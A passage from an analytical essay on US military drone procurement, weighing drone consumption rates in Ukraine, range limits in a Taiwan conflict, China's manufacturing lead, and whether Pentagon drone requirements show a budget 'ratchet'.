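Even 11 drones cost far less than one Javelin anti-tank missile, which works out to about $325,000 in the 2027 budget request, so a drone that usually fails can still be worth buying. The real number of drones needed per target is higher, because many hits only damage a vehicle. Drones also tend to fail together, as missiles with the same faulty fuse do, because one jammer may stop every drone on the same frequency. Spending on different guidance systems may then help more than buying extra drones.

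Armies also use up drones every day, whereas nuclear planners wanted enough weapons for one war that might never come. The number of drones a force needs therefore depends heavily on how fast it expects to use them. In the first years of the war, observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, the Drone Dominance target of 300,000 would last two and a half years. For 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, or 375,000 a month. If drones were used as fast as that, 300,000 would last 24 days.

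But American forces might not fight that way. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of artillery shells and could not control the air, and its troops face the enemy across a narrow front. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would operate across long stretches of ocean. The Switchblade 600, one of Replicator's first choices, has a range of roughly 40 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Such a drone could help troops already on the island or a ship close to shore, but it can't replace long-range missiles, which some observers feared would lose money to Replicator. Ukraine's experience is much better evidence for buying small drones for a land war in Europe than for buying any particular number for the Pacific.

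China's strength in drones is manufacturing. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese company, had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, which left American forces trying to avoid a supply chain that China dominated. In a long war, the side that can replace its drones faster would have a large advantage, and a country cannot build an industry after the fighting starts. This is a good argument for setting a target for production capacity, but a weaker one for matching China drone for drone, because American attack drones would mostly be aimed at ships, vehicles and launchers, whose numbers do not rise when China makes more quadcopters. The number of Chinese drones matters much more for planning defences, since each incoming drone may need its own interceptor.

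### Applying the three tests

The first test is whether requirements rose without a greater threat. By that test, most of the growth in drone requirements does not look like a ratchet, because the threat had changed by 2023 and kept changing. Marks, DAWG's director, pointed to Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own drones, develops tactics and targets Ukrainian artillery and supply lines. His evidence came from open sources and he was defending his own organisation's budget, but the damage Russian drones have done in Ukraine is not in doubt. Rubicon's example supports organising drone units differently more than it supports any particular budget. Marks did not explain in his testimony why DAWG should need $54.6 billion rather than $10 billion or $100 billion.

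The second test gives the clearest signs of a ratchet. Replicator's quantity followed what programmes could deliver, Drone Dominance's follows what factories can learn to make, and the size of DAWG's request depended on a budget procedure that seemed to offer a great deal of money at once. A target based on production is easier to defend for drones than it was for warheads, where it was a reason for suspicion, because the ability to produce drones is part of what a force needs. The Pentagon could better justify such a target by publishing the monthly losses it expects in different wars and the production rate needed to replace them.

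One of the new command's stated aims is "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. This comparison can show whether a type of drone is worth buying, but not how many to buy. If the enemy fires a $500,000 interceptor at each $5,000 drone, the exchange looks as good for the millionth drone as for the first. A limit would have to come from the number of useful targets or the enemy's stock of interceptors.

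It is too early to apply the third test, because the need has not fallen. The ratchet might not hold for drones, because their batteries age and their software and radios go out of date. An arsenal becomes less useful unless the Pentagon keeps paying to replace it, so Congress would have regular chances to buy fewer. But the companies that expanded to fill the first orders, and the officers who built careers around the drones, would have reasons to ask for the next orders.
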